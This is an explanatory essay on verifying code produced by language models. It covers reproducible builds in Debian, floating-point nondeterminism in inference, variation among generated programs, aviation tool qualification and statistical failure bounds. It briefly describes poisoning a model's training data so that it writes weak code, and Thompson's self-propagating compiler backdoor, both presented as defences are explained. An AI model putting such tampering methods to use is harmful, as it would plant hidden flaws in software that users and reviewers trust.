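# Verifying code written by stochastic generators, and the reproducibility of large training runs

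## What it means to verify a program, and what rebuilding it shows

Program verification is the study of how to establish whether a program does what it is supposed to do. Its methods were developed for code that people wrote by hand and a compiler translated into machine instructions. Language models now write programs too, and a training run produces the model itself in the form of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Both processes involve chance, so the same request can produce two different programs, and running the same training recipe twice usually produces two different sets of weights.

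A generator is whatever produces the output being checked, whether a language model that writes programs or a training run that produces weights. An artifact is one output of a generator. Engineers identify it by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file that changes if even one bit of the file changes.

### From training data to a running program

Training code reads a dataset and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights. Inference software then loads the finished weights and a prompt, and generates source code one word or word fragment at a time. A compiler translates that source into a binary, which a processor runs. A fault can enter at any of these steps and persist through the rest. Someone who tampers with the training data may cause the model to write a subtle weakness into the source, and a reviewer who sees only the source can't tell where the weakness originated.

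Weights are code in roughly the way a script is. A fairly small inference program reads them, instead of the processor executing them directly, and the same program behaves quite differently with other weights. But no person wrote them, and no person can read them the way a programmer reads a script. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) compares training to compiling and lists what jointly determines the weights: the training code, the dataset, settings such as the learning rate, the random numbers drawn during the run, the software toolchain and the hardware. Reconstructing the weights requires all of these.

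Training a model is only partly like compiling a program. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of a text that a programmer can read. Training has no equivalent text, because a dataset holds examples, and nobody can work out from them exactly what the finished model will do. Even a perfect repeat of a training run would therefore show only where the weights came from, not whether they are any good.

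Such generators already write most of the code that at least one AI company adds to its own software. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's own figure that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging into its production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the typical Anthropic engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. The number of lines is still the relevant measure for verification, because someone or something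 has to check each line. Some of that code presumably goes into the software that trains later models.

### Correctness, origin and transfer

Someone who asks whether an artifact can be trusted may be asking whether it meets its specification (correctness), whether it came from the inputs its maker declares (origin), or whether a result about it also holds for the next artifact from the same generator (transfer). Evidence that settles one of these questions may not settle the others.

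A program is correct only relative to a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. For a sorting program, the specification might be that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the elements of the input. The second requirement is needed because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. It finds faults with little effort, but a function that takes two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, and no test suite can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification on every permitted input.

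The trusted base of a verification result is everything unproved that must be correct for the result to hold: the program that checks the proof, the specification, the compiler and the hardware. If the specification omits the requirement about elements, the empty-list program passes with a valid proof. If the compiler mistranslates the program, the proof still holds for the source code but may not hold for the binary that people run. The person or program that found the proof does not have to be part of the trusted base, because the proof checker can verify the finished proof independently.

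An artifact's origin, or provenance, is the history of which inputs and process produced it. A signed record can document that history, but the reader then has to trust that the signer is honest and secure. Repeating the process is a stronger check where it is possible. Neither check shows that a program is correct, because a faithful build from the declared source contains every mistake in that source. Whether a sorting program sorts correctly also does not depend on who wrote it.

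With a conventional compiler, engineers rarely have to ask whether verification results still hold after a rebuild. The same source and settings normally produce the same binary, so everything they learned about the old file holds for the new one. With a stochastic generator, the next artifact has a different hash, and the existing tests and proofs were done on the previous one.

### The same bits, on one machine or on any

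Checking a computation's origin by repeating it works only if the repeat gives the same bits. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software and settings. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different hardware and in different cluster arrangements. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a small language model that they trained so that outsiders can audit each training step. They note that people often conflate the two properties, and that the "deterministic mode" of most machine-learning frameworks provides only determinism.

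The difference arises largely from the way computers store numbers. A floating-point number keeps a fixed count of significant digits, about 16 decimal digits in the usual 64-bit format, and the hardware rounds the result of nearly every operation to a value that it can store. The order of operations then affects the result. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, which summarises *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a compact example, in which 1e20 stands for 10 to the power of 20:

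(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the grouping of a sum can change its value. Near 1e20, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 to 1e20 rounds back to 1e20, and subtracting 1e20 then gives 0. If the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added, the result is 0.1.

Suppose that one machine always adds the 0.1 before subtracting and another always subtracts first. Each is deterministic, but the first always gives 0 and the second always gives 0.1. Real hardware differs in this way. As Donaghy and colleagues explain, a GPU (the parallel processor on which most training runs) may split a long sum across thousands of lanes and combine the partial sums in a pattern specific to that hardware, while an ordinary processor may add from one end to the other. Changing the order of addition, called the reduction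 order, usually alters only the last bits of the result. The same operation can also compile to different instructions. Some hardware computes a × b + c with a single rounding, while other hardware rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Any of these differences is enough to change a file's hash, and comparing two hashes can't show how much the files differ.

### Rebuilding from source

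Ordinary software is much easier to reproduce than a training run, because compilers work mostly on text and whole numbers, where the grouping of operations doesn't change the result. A large community has worked on reproducing software for more than a decade. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) describes the problem the community is trying to solve: anyone can get the source code of free software, but most people install binaries that somebody else compiled, and no one, including whoever compiled them, really knows how closely the binaries match the source. An attacker who controls a build server can add a back door to the binary and leave the source clean.

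A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy of the result. The distributor publishes the source, the binary and a record of the environment. Others recreate that environment on their own machines, compile the source and compare hashes. If several independent builders get the same hash as the published binary, an attacker who tampered with it would have had to corrupt all of their builds in the same way. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, reported in June on a demonstration of a Debian system that enforces such agreement. A tool called repro-threshold intercepts every package download and requests signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders. Installation proceeds only if the package and all its dependencies have been rebuilt identically.

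Most mismatches have mundane causes. Levsen's list consists mainly of the names of build directories and timestamps that the compiler writes into the binary, but he adds that there might be back doors among the rest. The community works so hard on the last few per cent because, as long as thousands of packages fail for harmless reasons, nobody will investigate each failure, and a malicious one can go unnoticed.

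Debian, a major Linux distribution, changed its rules in May 2026, when Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Since then, the software that admits packages to the next release, code-named forky, has blocked new packages that the rebuilders cannot reproduce and existing ones that used to reproduce but no longer do. The rule is less strict than "must" suggests. Gevers invited maintainers to apply for exceptions in a follow-up message, and according to Levsen's slides, the release team does not yet remove older packages that fail.

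Levsen put forky at 97.2% reproducible on amd64, the architecture of most PCs and servers, and at 98.3% for packages that do not depend on the architecture. Those figures come from rebuilding the packages Debian ships in the environment it recorded for them. A separate stress test deliberately varies the build conditions to expose hidden dependencies on them, and its results are a little lower. In June, Reproducible Builds reported that 36,485 forky packages on amd64, or 95.4%, built reproducibly under this test, while 1,256 compiled but produced different output. Gevers considers the rebuild of shipped packages the more important measure, since users want to know about the binaries they have.

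Results elsewhere are uneven. The July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds (2026) covers a study by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. Two automated rebuilding tools matched the published file byte for byte in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. After applying rules that strip out insignificant differences, the researchers could show equivalence for 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds whose source matched. In another study in the report, Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, had earlier confirmed as reproducible. They compiled 83% of them, and 94% of those still came out identical. Missing dependencies caused most of the compilation failures, so even a build that was once reproducible needs somebody to preserve its dependencies.

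### Thompson's attack and Wheeler's answer

Agreement among rebuilders is weaker evidence if they all use the same compiler. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* showed how an attacker could exploit a shared compiler, building on an earlier idea from Paul Karger and Roger Schell. The attacker makes two changes to a compiler. The first inserts a back door when the compiler compiles the login program. The second inserts both changes into the new compiler binary when the compiler compiles its own source. The attacker then restores the clean compiler source and compiles it with the altered binary. The new compiler still has both changes, but no source file contains them. Everyone who rebuilds the login program with this compiler gets the same binary with the same hash, and that binary contains the back door.

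Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a defence that uses a second, unrelated compiler. Let A be the compiler binary under suspicion. Its parent is the compiler that supposedly produced it, often an earlier version of the same program. The tester has the source code for both, plus a trusted compiler T from another supplier. The test runs as follows.

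1. The tester compiles the parent's source with T and calls the resulting binary stage 1.
2. The tester compiles A's source with stage 1 and calls the resulting binary stage 2.
3. The tester compares stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

Stage 1 and the original parent binary will normally be different files, because two compilers choose different machine instructions for the same source. But both are translations of the same parent source, so they should behave identically and turn A's source into the same output. Stage 2 should therefore equal A. If A carries a hidden alteration of Thompson's kind, stage 2 will lack it, since the suspect binary had no part in making stage 2, and the comparison will fail. T can be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it translates the parent's source accurately and does not contain the same alteration.

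The parent compiler must be deterministic for untampered compilers to pass the test reliably. If the parent draws a random number to name something in its output, for example, the parent binary and stage 1 will turn the same source into different files, and stage 2 will not match A even though nobody has tampered with anything. Wheeler proves separately that a match is sufficient evidence and that untampered compilers always produce one. The first proof shows that if stage 2 equals A, then A corresponds to its source, whether or not the parent is deterministic. The second shows that stage 2 always equals A in the absence of tampering, but it assumes that the parent's source describes a deterministic and portable program. Randomness in the parent therefore makes untampered compilers fail without helping corrupted ones pass, and people soon ignore a test that untampered compilers fail. T need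 not be deterministic, because any accurate translation of the parent's source will serve as stage 1.

Wheeler applied the method to tcc, a small C compiler; to a small Lisp compiler and a deliberately corrupted version of it; and to GCC, a large industrial compiler. The work on tcc revealed a defect in the handling of 8-bit values and a problem with one kind of numerical constant.

The comparison fails when a training run replaces the parent compiler, because training is not deterministic. Donaghy and colleagues describe this problem for the most open language models, whose developers publish the weights, data and recipe. Someone who follows the recipe exactly will still get slightly different weights, so they cannot tell from the mismatch whether the developers followed it themselves.

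### Where the source came from

Rebuilding a program takes its source as given. Levsen says that insecure software remains insecure when people build it reproducibly. A matching hash also does not show whether a person or a language model wrote the source, or what prompt the model was given. Debian's developers voted on AI-assisted contributions in August 2026. The winning option encourages contributors to disclose AI assistance but does not require it, as Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (2026) reports. Contributors are responsible for the quality of their changes and must review what a model produced before uploading it.

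Debian thus relies on human review for everything that happens before compilation. Help Net Security discusses this alongside an analysis by the security company OX Security of more than 300 code repositories, 50 of which used AI coding tools. The analysis found that the models' code was no worse, line for line, than people's. The problem was its volume. When teams had more code, the first steps they dropped were reading, running and arguing about it.

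## Why the same request produces different programs

A language model writes a program one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The inference software converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random, appends it to the text and starts again with the longer text. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

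p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens are possible and their logits are 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the first token's share rises to 87%, and at T = 2 it falls to 51%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software treats this setting as a special case and always takes the token with the highest logit, which is known as greedy decoding. Many interfaces offer two further settings. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

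Output can be reproducible even when its tokens are drawn at random. Computers draw from a pseudo-random generator, whose whole sequence follows from one starting number, the seed. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, the software draws the same tokens at any temperature, but it is difficult to get exactly the same probabilities.

### How small differences compound

Suppose that whenever two runs of the same request have matched so far, they choose the same next token with probability q. They then match on all n tokens with probability q^n. If q = 0.999, the probability that two runs produce the same 1,000 tokens, or roughly a hundred lines of code, is about 37%.

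An agreement rate of 0.999 per token is already high. Two runs that draw independently agree that often only where a single token has about 99.95% of the probability, because both have to draw it. With the three tokens above at T = 1, they agree 51% of the time. To agree on all 1,000 tokens in 99 cases out of 100, they would need a rate of 0.99999 per token. At that rate, they would agree completely only about 28% of the time over 128,000 tokens, the output limit per request given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

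Treating q as constant is a simplification, because much of a program is nearly forced, like the bracket that closes an expression. The real choices come at a few points, such as what to call a variable or whether to use a loop or recursion. Each token depends on the text before it, so once two runs choose differently, the difference can affect everything that follows. Either choice changes the hash, but a different variable name may change only the spelling, while a run that has begun a recursive solution will probably finish one.

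Coding agents, which write code over many steps and run commands in between, have another source of variation. The output of each command becomes part of the text that the model continues. A test that times out in one run and finishes in the other can therefore make the two runs diverge, even if every earlier token was the same.

### Why temperature zero does not end the variation

The same prompt can produce different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 distinct completions, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 agreed on the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace,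 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The calculation that produces a language model's next token does not normally depend on the order in which a GPU's cores finish, though that unpredictable order had been the usual explanation for the different outputs. The order does affect some GPU programs, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The order of addition then varies, and so does the rounding. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical bit for bit.

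The variation comes from other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch to use the GPU more efficiently, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, divides up its work. Matrix multiplication, for example, consists of many long sums. When the batch is large, there are enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core computes whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, the kernel splits each sum among several cores to avoid leaving cores idle, then combines the parts. This changes the reduction order, which changes the last bits of the logits. The same token usually still has the highest logit, but when the top two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order, and the text differs from that point on.

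Each kernel is therefore deterministic, and a server that received exactly the same requests at the same moments would give the same answers. But a user can't see or control the other requests. Those requests affect the user's answer only through the size of the batch, so their text does not affect it. Servers that run on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Only three operations in a typical model needed changing, since the others involve no long sums. For matrix multiplication, the company divided the work the same way for all batch sizes, which made the operation about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's library. Attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, was harder because its sums grow with the text and have to be split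 among cores to finish quickly. The usual kernel cuts each sum into as many equal pieces as it takes to keep the cores busy, so 1,000 entries might become four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of a piece instead, so the same 1,000 entries become three pieces of 256 and one of 232 under any load.

With these kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on one GPU, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the default settings of vLLM, a widely used inference server. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60% longer than the default. The company had not put much work into optimising either version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another open-source inference server,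 adopted the approach.

A system called LLM-42 slows down only the requests that need determinism. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system generates text with the ordinary fast kernels and periodically replays the work with a fixed batch shape. If the replay gives a different token, the system goes back to that point and continues from there.

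### The same model on different GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels make inference deterministic under any load on one type of GPU, but they don't make it bitwise reproducible across different types. NVIDIA's libraries choose different kernels for different GPUs, and those kernels add numbers in different orders. Most of the arithmetic also runs on tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices in one step. NVIDIA does not document how tensor cores round internally, and researchers have found differences between generations.

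Cooper and colleagues measured the effect on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. They ran three small open-weight models on four sets of mathematics and science problems with greedy decoding. The models used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Across the twelve combinations of model and problem set, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs, with a median of about 85%. Repeated runs on the same GPU also sometimes differed, because the batches were made up differently. In ten of the combinations, 6% to 25% of comparisons between such runs showed a difference. The other two combinations showed none.

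Their analysis explains these numbers by comparing the hardware's error with the margin g, the difference between the two highest logits. At T = 1, the leading token is exp(g) times as probable as the runner-up. The median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, so at a typical position the leading token was at least 50 times as probable. But at about 1% of positions the margin was below 0.1, which made the leading token at most about 10% more probable. For x below 0.1, the share of positions with a margin below x was close to ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. Switching GPUs in bfloat16 changed the margin by a median of 0.063.

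A rough calculation shows how this affects a whole answer. The error can flip a token only if it is larger than the margin and has the right sign, and the sign is right half the time. With ρ = 0.1, the chance of a flip is about ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or 0.3% per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^1000, or about 95%. When Cooper and colleagues applied a more exact version of this calculation to their own data, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. Because the relation is linear, making the error ten times smaller makes flips ten times rarer, so more precise arithmetic reduces the problem but can't eliminate it.

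LayerCast, an earlier method, stores the weights in 16 bits but does the arithmetic in 32, which reduced the median change in the margin between an A100 and an L40S to 0.000018. Seven of the twelve combinations then showed no differences between GPUs, and in the others at most 0.51% of the problems differed. The GPUs still added numbers in different orders, but LayerCast made this unlikely to change the output.

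ReproFuse, the method Cooper and colleagues propose, fixes the order of addition. For each matrix multiplication, the shape of the matrices alone determines how the kernel splits up and adds the numbers. The kernel uses ordinary arithmetic units, which follow a published rounding standard, instead of tensor cores. It also doesn't use autotuning, the common practice of trying several configurations on the local machine and keeping the fastest. When the researchers ran an autotuner on nine matrix shapes, it chose the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three shapes. Even on a single GPU, a second search chose a different configuration for one shape.

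ReproFuse's matrix multiplications matched bit for bit on all three GPUs in every test. Whole answers matched in eleven of the twelve combinations, and in the twelfth the answer to one problem differed. The researchers traced that difference to the H100's attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, even though it does not use tensor cores, the H100's main advantage in ordinary inference. All the hardware came from NVIDIA, and the researchers regard reproducibility across manufacturers as an open problem.

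Differences in the generated text sometimes change the result. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which introduced LayerCast, Yuan, Li and colleagues varied the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across twelve such configurations, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. For a program, the corresponding question is whether the different versions behave differently when run.

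### How much generated programs vary

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this variation directly in an early study, *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*. They sent each of 829 programming problems from three standard collections to GPT-3.5 five times with the same prompt. They then ran all five programs on the collection's tests and compared the outputs, so two programs that gave the same wrong answer counted as agreeing.

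| Problem collection | Problems | No test on which all five programs agreed, T = 1 | The same at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 75.76% | 43.64% |
| APPS | 500 | 51.00% | 27.40% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 47.56% | 18.29% |

When Ouyang and colleagues compared the five programs generated from each request two at a time at T = 1, the outputs matched on average in 27% of the tests for CodeContests, 47% for APPS and 67% for HumanEval. Their conclusion that in most cases the model writes programs with completely different behaviour is too strong, because a single deviating program out of five makes a test count as a mismatch. The variation still matters for correctness. In 39.63% of the HumanEval problems, at least one of the five programs passed every test and at least one other failed every test, so a developer who made a single request could have received either by chance.

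Lowering the temperature reduced the variation but hardly affected quality. On CodeContests, the programs passed an average of 15% of the tests at T = 0 and 16% at T = 1. The researchers could not explain why the output still varied at T = 0, but suggested several possible causes, including floating-point errors. Another of their results fits the later explanation based on batches. Five programs generated in a single request at T = 0 had practically identical text, whereas five separate requests produced different programs. The server may well have computed the five programs in the single request together, under the same load.

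GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an average over many programs can vary much less than the individual programs do. The study had three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) each write three independent C++ programs, one per round, for each of 851 competitive programming tasks at temperature 1. It then ran the programs with sanitizers, tools that report memory errors and arithmetic overflows as they happen. Across the three rounds, the share of compiled programs with such an error ranged from 8.2% to 8.9% for Gemma, 8.5% to 10.3% for LLaMA, and 9.5% to 10.0% for Qwen.

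Rates this stable are evidence about the model as a generator, but a user can't infer from them whether a particular program contains an error, since the rate would stay the same if a different 9% of the tasks went wrong in each round. Changing the prompt also made little measurable difference to the averages. When Mahmud and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompts for 100 of the tasks, the share of programs that passed every test went from 19.4% to 18.1%. Sanitizer errors fell from 16.8% to 12.9%, which could easily be chance in a sample of that size.

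The checking tools can also give different results on the same program. The study also used ESBMC, which searches for errors on all possible inputs up to a fixed number of loop repetitions and stops after 60 seconds. How much it checks in that time depends on how busy the machine is. Across 8,918 programs, 1,695 of them written by humans, two runs with the same configuration gave different verdicts on 537. A record of such a check therefore has to include the verdict, because repeating the check may not reproduce it.

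### What users of commercial models can control

Someone who runs an open-weight model can choose the temperature, fix the seed and install batch-invariant kernels. Customers of a commercial service have only the settings that the provider offers, and some providers have been removing them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported from Claude Opus 4.7 on and ignores them if a customer sends them. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out all three and warns that some values cause an error. For the preceding version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* states that temperature must be 1.0 or unset and top-p must be 0.99 or unset, so greedy decoding is not available for that model on Amazon's service. Its reasoning is also always on, so the model generates a variable amount of text before it starts writing the program.

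In autumn 2025 Google Cloud described its seed setting as a preview feature with which the model makes a "best effort" to repeat its answer. It said responses at temperature 0 were mostly deterministic but could still vary somewhat.

A customer of such a service can save the program, the prompt and the name of the model, but can't use a repeat of the request to show that the model wrote that program from that prompt. The repeat will probably produce a different program even if the record is accurate.

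### Is the prompt source code?

Suppose a team runs a model with fixed weights, greedy decoding, and kernels that give bit-identical results under any load and on any hardware. The same prompt then always produces the same program. The model now looks like a compiler with the prompt as its source code, and it may seem that the team could store and review the prompts and treat the programs as disposable output.

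The comparison partly holds, because anyone with the weights, the software and the prompt can regenerate the program and compare hashes, as independent rebuilders do with Debian packages. If the model wrote a faulty program, an engineer can replay the exact run and look for where it went wrong. Cooper and colleagues mention companies in finance, healthcare and law that have to replay a model's exact response for an audit, and automated tests in which engineers can't distinguish a real change from numerical noise without exact replay.

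The replay needs the complete prompt, though, and part of it may be invisible to the user. The template that turns a user's message into input for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues spread a series of runs over two calendar days, up to 37.6% of the problems gave different output on GPUs that would otherwise have agreed. This looked like a hardware effect until they held the date constant. A timestamp in source code harmlessly changes a few bytes of the compiled binary, but a date in a prompt can influence every token of the output.

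Unlike a compiler, a model may produce programs that behave differently when only the wording of a request changes. A programmer who adds a comment to a C program or renames a local variable can rely on the compiler to preserve the program's behaviour, because the language definition says that such changes have no effect. No such rule applies to prompts. "Sort the customers by name" and "Put the customers in order of name" mean the same to most readers, but they are different sequences of tokens. A deterministic model will produce the same program each time it is given the same prompt, but these two prompts may produce different programs.

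A C compiler can also be wrong in a way that a model can't, because the C standard defines what a C program does. If the binary does something else, the compiler has a bug, and a mathematician can in principle prove that a compiler has none. Nothing defines "Sort the customers by name" that precisely. One program may put capital letters before small ones, while another ignores case. One may place customers without a name at the top, while another leaves them out. A user may dislike either program, but neither mistranslates the prompt. Making the model's calculation reproducible down to the last bit determines which program it will write, but not which program would be right.

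Programming languages also leave some behavior undefined. In C++, adding two signed integers is undefined if the result is too large for the type, and Mahmud and colleagues found this fault in many of the generated programs. But the C++ standard identifies what it leaves undefined, so programmers and tools can look for code that relies on it, whereas an ordinary prompt has no explicit boundary between what it specifies and what it leaves open.

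Because a prompt has no defined meaning, Wheeler's defence against Thompson's attack also cannot be used on language models. The defence relies on two correct compilers turning the same source into programs that behave identically. Two language models given the same prompt need not produce programs that behave identically, so a difference is not evidence that anyone has tampered with either model. The same is true of two versions of one model. A compiler upgrade should not change the behaviour of a correct program, whereas Anthropic advises customers who move to Claude Fable 5.2 to check their existing prompts and repeat their own evaluations.

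A user can make a prompt much more precise by stating the required behaviour on every input in a formal notation. That specification is then the standard of correctness, and the rest of the prompt is closer to a manager's instructions to a programmer than to source code. A team that keeps only its prompts has to check the program again after every change of wording or model. Keeping the program lets the team also keep the program's tests and proofs.

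## What checking one generated program says about the next

When a model writes a new program, a team can verify the program from scratch, or it can try to qualify the generator, which means collecting evidence about the model that would justify skipping some of the checks. Aviation engineers have had detailed rules for qualifying conventional tools since long before language models wrote code.

### How aviation qualifies a tool

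Manufacturers normally develop software for civil aircraft under a standard called DO-178C, which requires more evidence the more harm a failure could do. A companion document, RTCA's *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (DO-330, 2011), covers tools such as compilers, code generators and test tools, which help to develop, transform, test or analyse other programs. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells applicants to meet the DO-330 objectives that apply.

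A tool needs qualification only if the manufacturer uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step and does not verify its output. Code generators are a common case. An engineer draws a control system as a diagram of connected blocks, and the generator turns the diagram into C. If the generator is unqualified, engineers have to review and test the C as if a person had written it. Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, explains that with a qualified generator, engineers can drop or reduce the verification of the generated code and test the diagram instead. The regulator then gives "certification credit" for the tool, meaning it accepts the tool's use as evidence that the manufacturer has met the objective.

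The credit is reasonable because a conventional generator follows written rules. Its requirements specify what code each kind of block must produce, and its developers can test every rule. The same rules produce each piece of the code for a large diagram, so the tests also provide evidence about diagrams nobody has drawn yet.

Qualifying a tool is expensive. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that DO-330 has five levels, chosen according to what an error in the tool could do to the software. Rapita Systems says that testing at the strictest level approaches what DO-178C requires for the most critical flight software. Qualification credit applies only within a specific airborne system, so a manufacturer can't simply carry it over to another aircraft. The tools used to build the tool may need qualification too. The industry's Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) confirms this for the four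 stricter levels when nobody verifies those tools' output. For a language model, the assessment would presumably have to include the training code and the numerical libraries that ran on the GPUs.

### Could a language model earn the same credit?

The argument that it could not runs as follows.

1. Certification credit covers outputs that nobody has checked, so the evidence from tested outputs has to carry over to untested ones.
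2. The evidence carries over only if the tool is predictable: the same input always gives the same output, and a written requirement defines the right output.
3. A language model is not predictable in this sense.
4. Somebody therefore has to check everything it produces.

ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, presented a version of this argument at a workshop in London in June 2026. Its slides, *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), are marked as work in progress and describe AI results as probabilistic approximations that do not really fit the determinism and predictability of qualification. ELISA also asks how the AI was trained, whether anyone can estimate its false positive and false negative rates, and whether anyone can explain its decisions. It concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. *Culture Clashes* (2026),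 a paper published by the engineering society SAE, analyses possible uses of language models throughout the engineering of safety-critical systems. It predicts large gains in efficiency but warns that the models remain prone to errors and that their output may not meet the quality requirements. Both are engineers' assessments and do not bind any regulator.

The weak point of the argument is the demand for identical outputs. A team that runs an open-weight model can make it deterministic, but getting the same answer to one prompt every time is no evidence that the answer to the next prompt will be correct. Engineers rely on electronic components that fail at random, as long as they know how often the components fail. A generator that samples programs at random and gets one in a million wrong would be more useful than a deterministic one that gets one in ten wrong.

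The lack of a written requirement is harder to overcome. An individual task such as sorting can have a precise specification, but the model has no list of rules that its developers could test one by one, so they can only sample its output. The statistical reply to the argument is to use those samples to estimate how many programs will be faulty, without predicting which ones.

### How many clean programs are enough

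Suppose a model produces a faulty program with probability p, independently each time. The probability that n programs in a row are all correct is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still compatible with such a run at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. After checking 300 programs and finding none faulty, the team can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a run of 300 correct programs would occur only 4.9% of the time.

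One faulty program among 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 470 programs with no more than one failure to get back to 1%. If the team corrects the prompt after the failure, it can't count the earlier successes, because the corrected prompt may have a different failure rate.

Thoroughly checking three hundred programs is worth the effort if the team will later generate many thousands more and can accept up to 1% of them being faulty. A bound of one in a million would take about three million correct programs, which is impractical. Like the sanitizer error rates, any such bound applies to the model's output as a whole, not to any particular program.

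### What a clean sample can miss

The calculation uses the number of correct programs, but a team usually observes the number that pass its tests. If the tests catch a fraction d of the faulty programs, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(dn).

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gives an idea of how small d can be. In its experiment, coding agents wrote 69 programs to one specification, and 48 of them passed all 200 random test cases. When those 48 were run on a million further cases, 21 failed at least once. Only four programs had been rejected for wrong answers in the 200 cases, and the other rejects had crashed or were never finished. The 200 cases had therefore caught four of the 25 programs that ran and turned out to be faulty, or 16%. With tests like these, 300 passes in a row would support a failure rate below about 6%, not 1%.

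The same arithmetic explains why so many faulty programs passed. For a single program, each random test case is a trial, so 200 passes show only that it fails on less than about 1.5% of inputs. The worst program that Ron and colleagues admitted failed on 10,469 of the million inputs, about 1%, and a program with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing 200 random cases. Most of the other faulty programs failed on fewer than one input in a thousand.

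A test can also check for the wrong thing. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes how a user of Vendetect, the security company's copied-code detector, asked Claude to fix a crash. Claude rewrote a recursive function, after which the tool no longer crashed but also produced no output. The original function was correct. The crash came from two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which Git could not handle on the user's file system. Anyone who tested only for the crash would have accepted the change.

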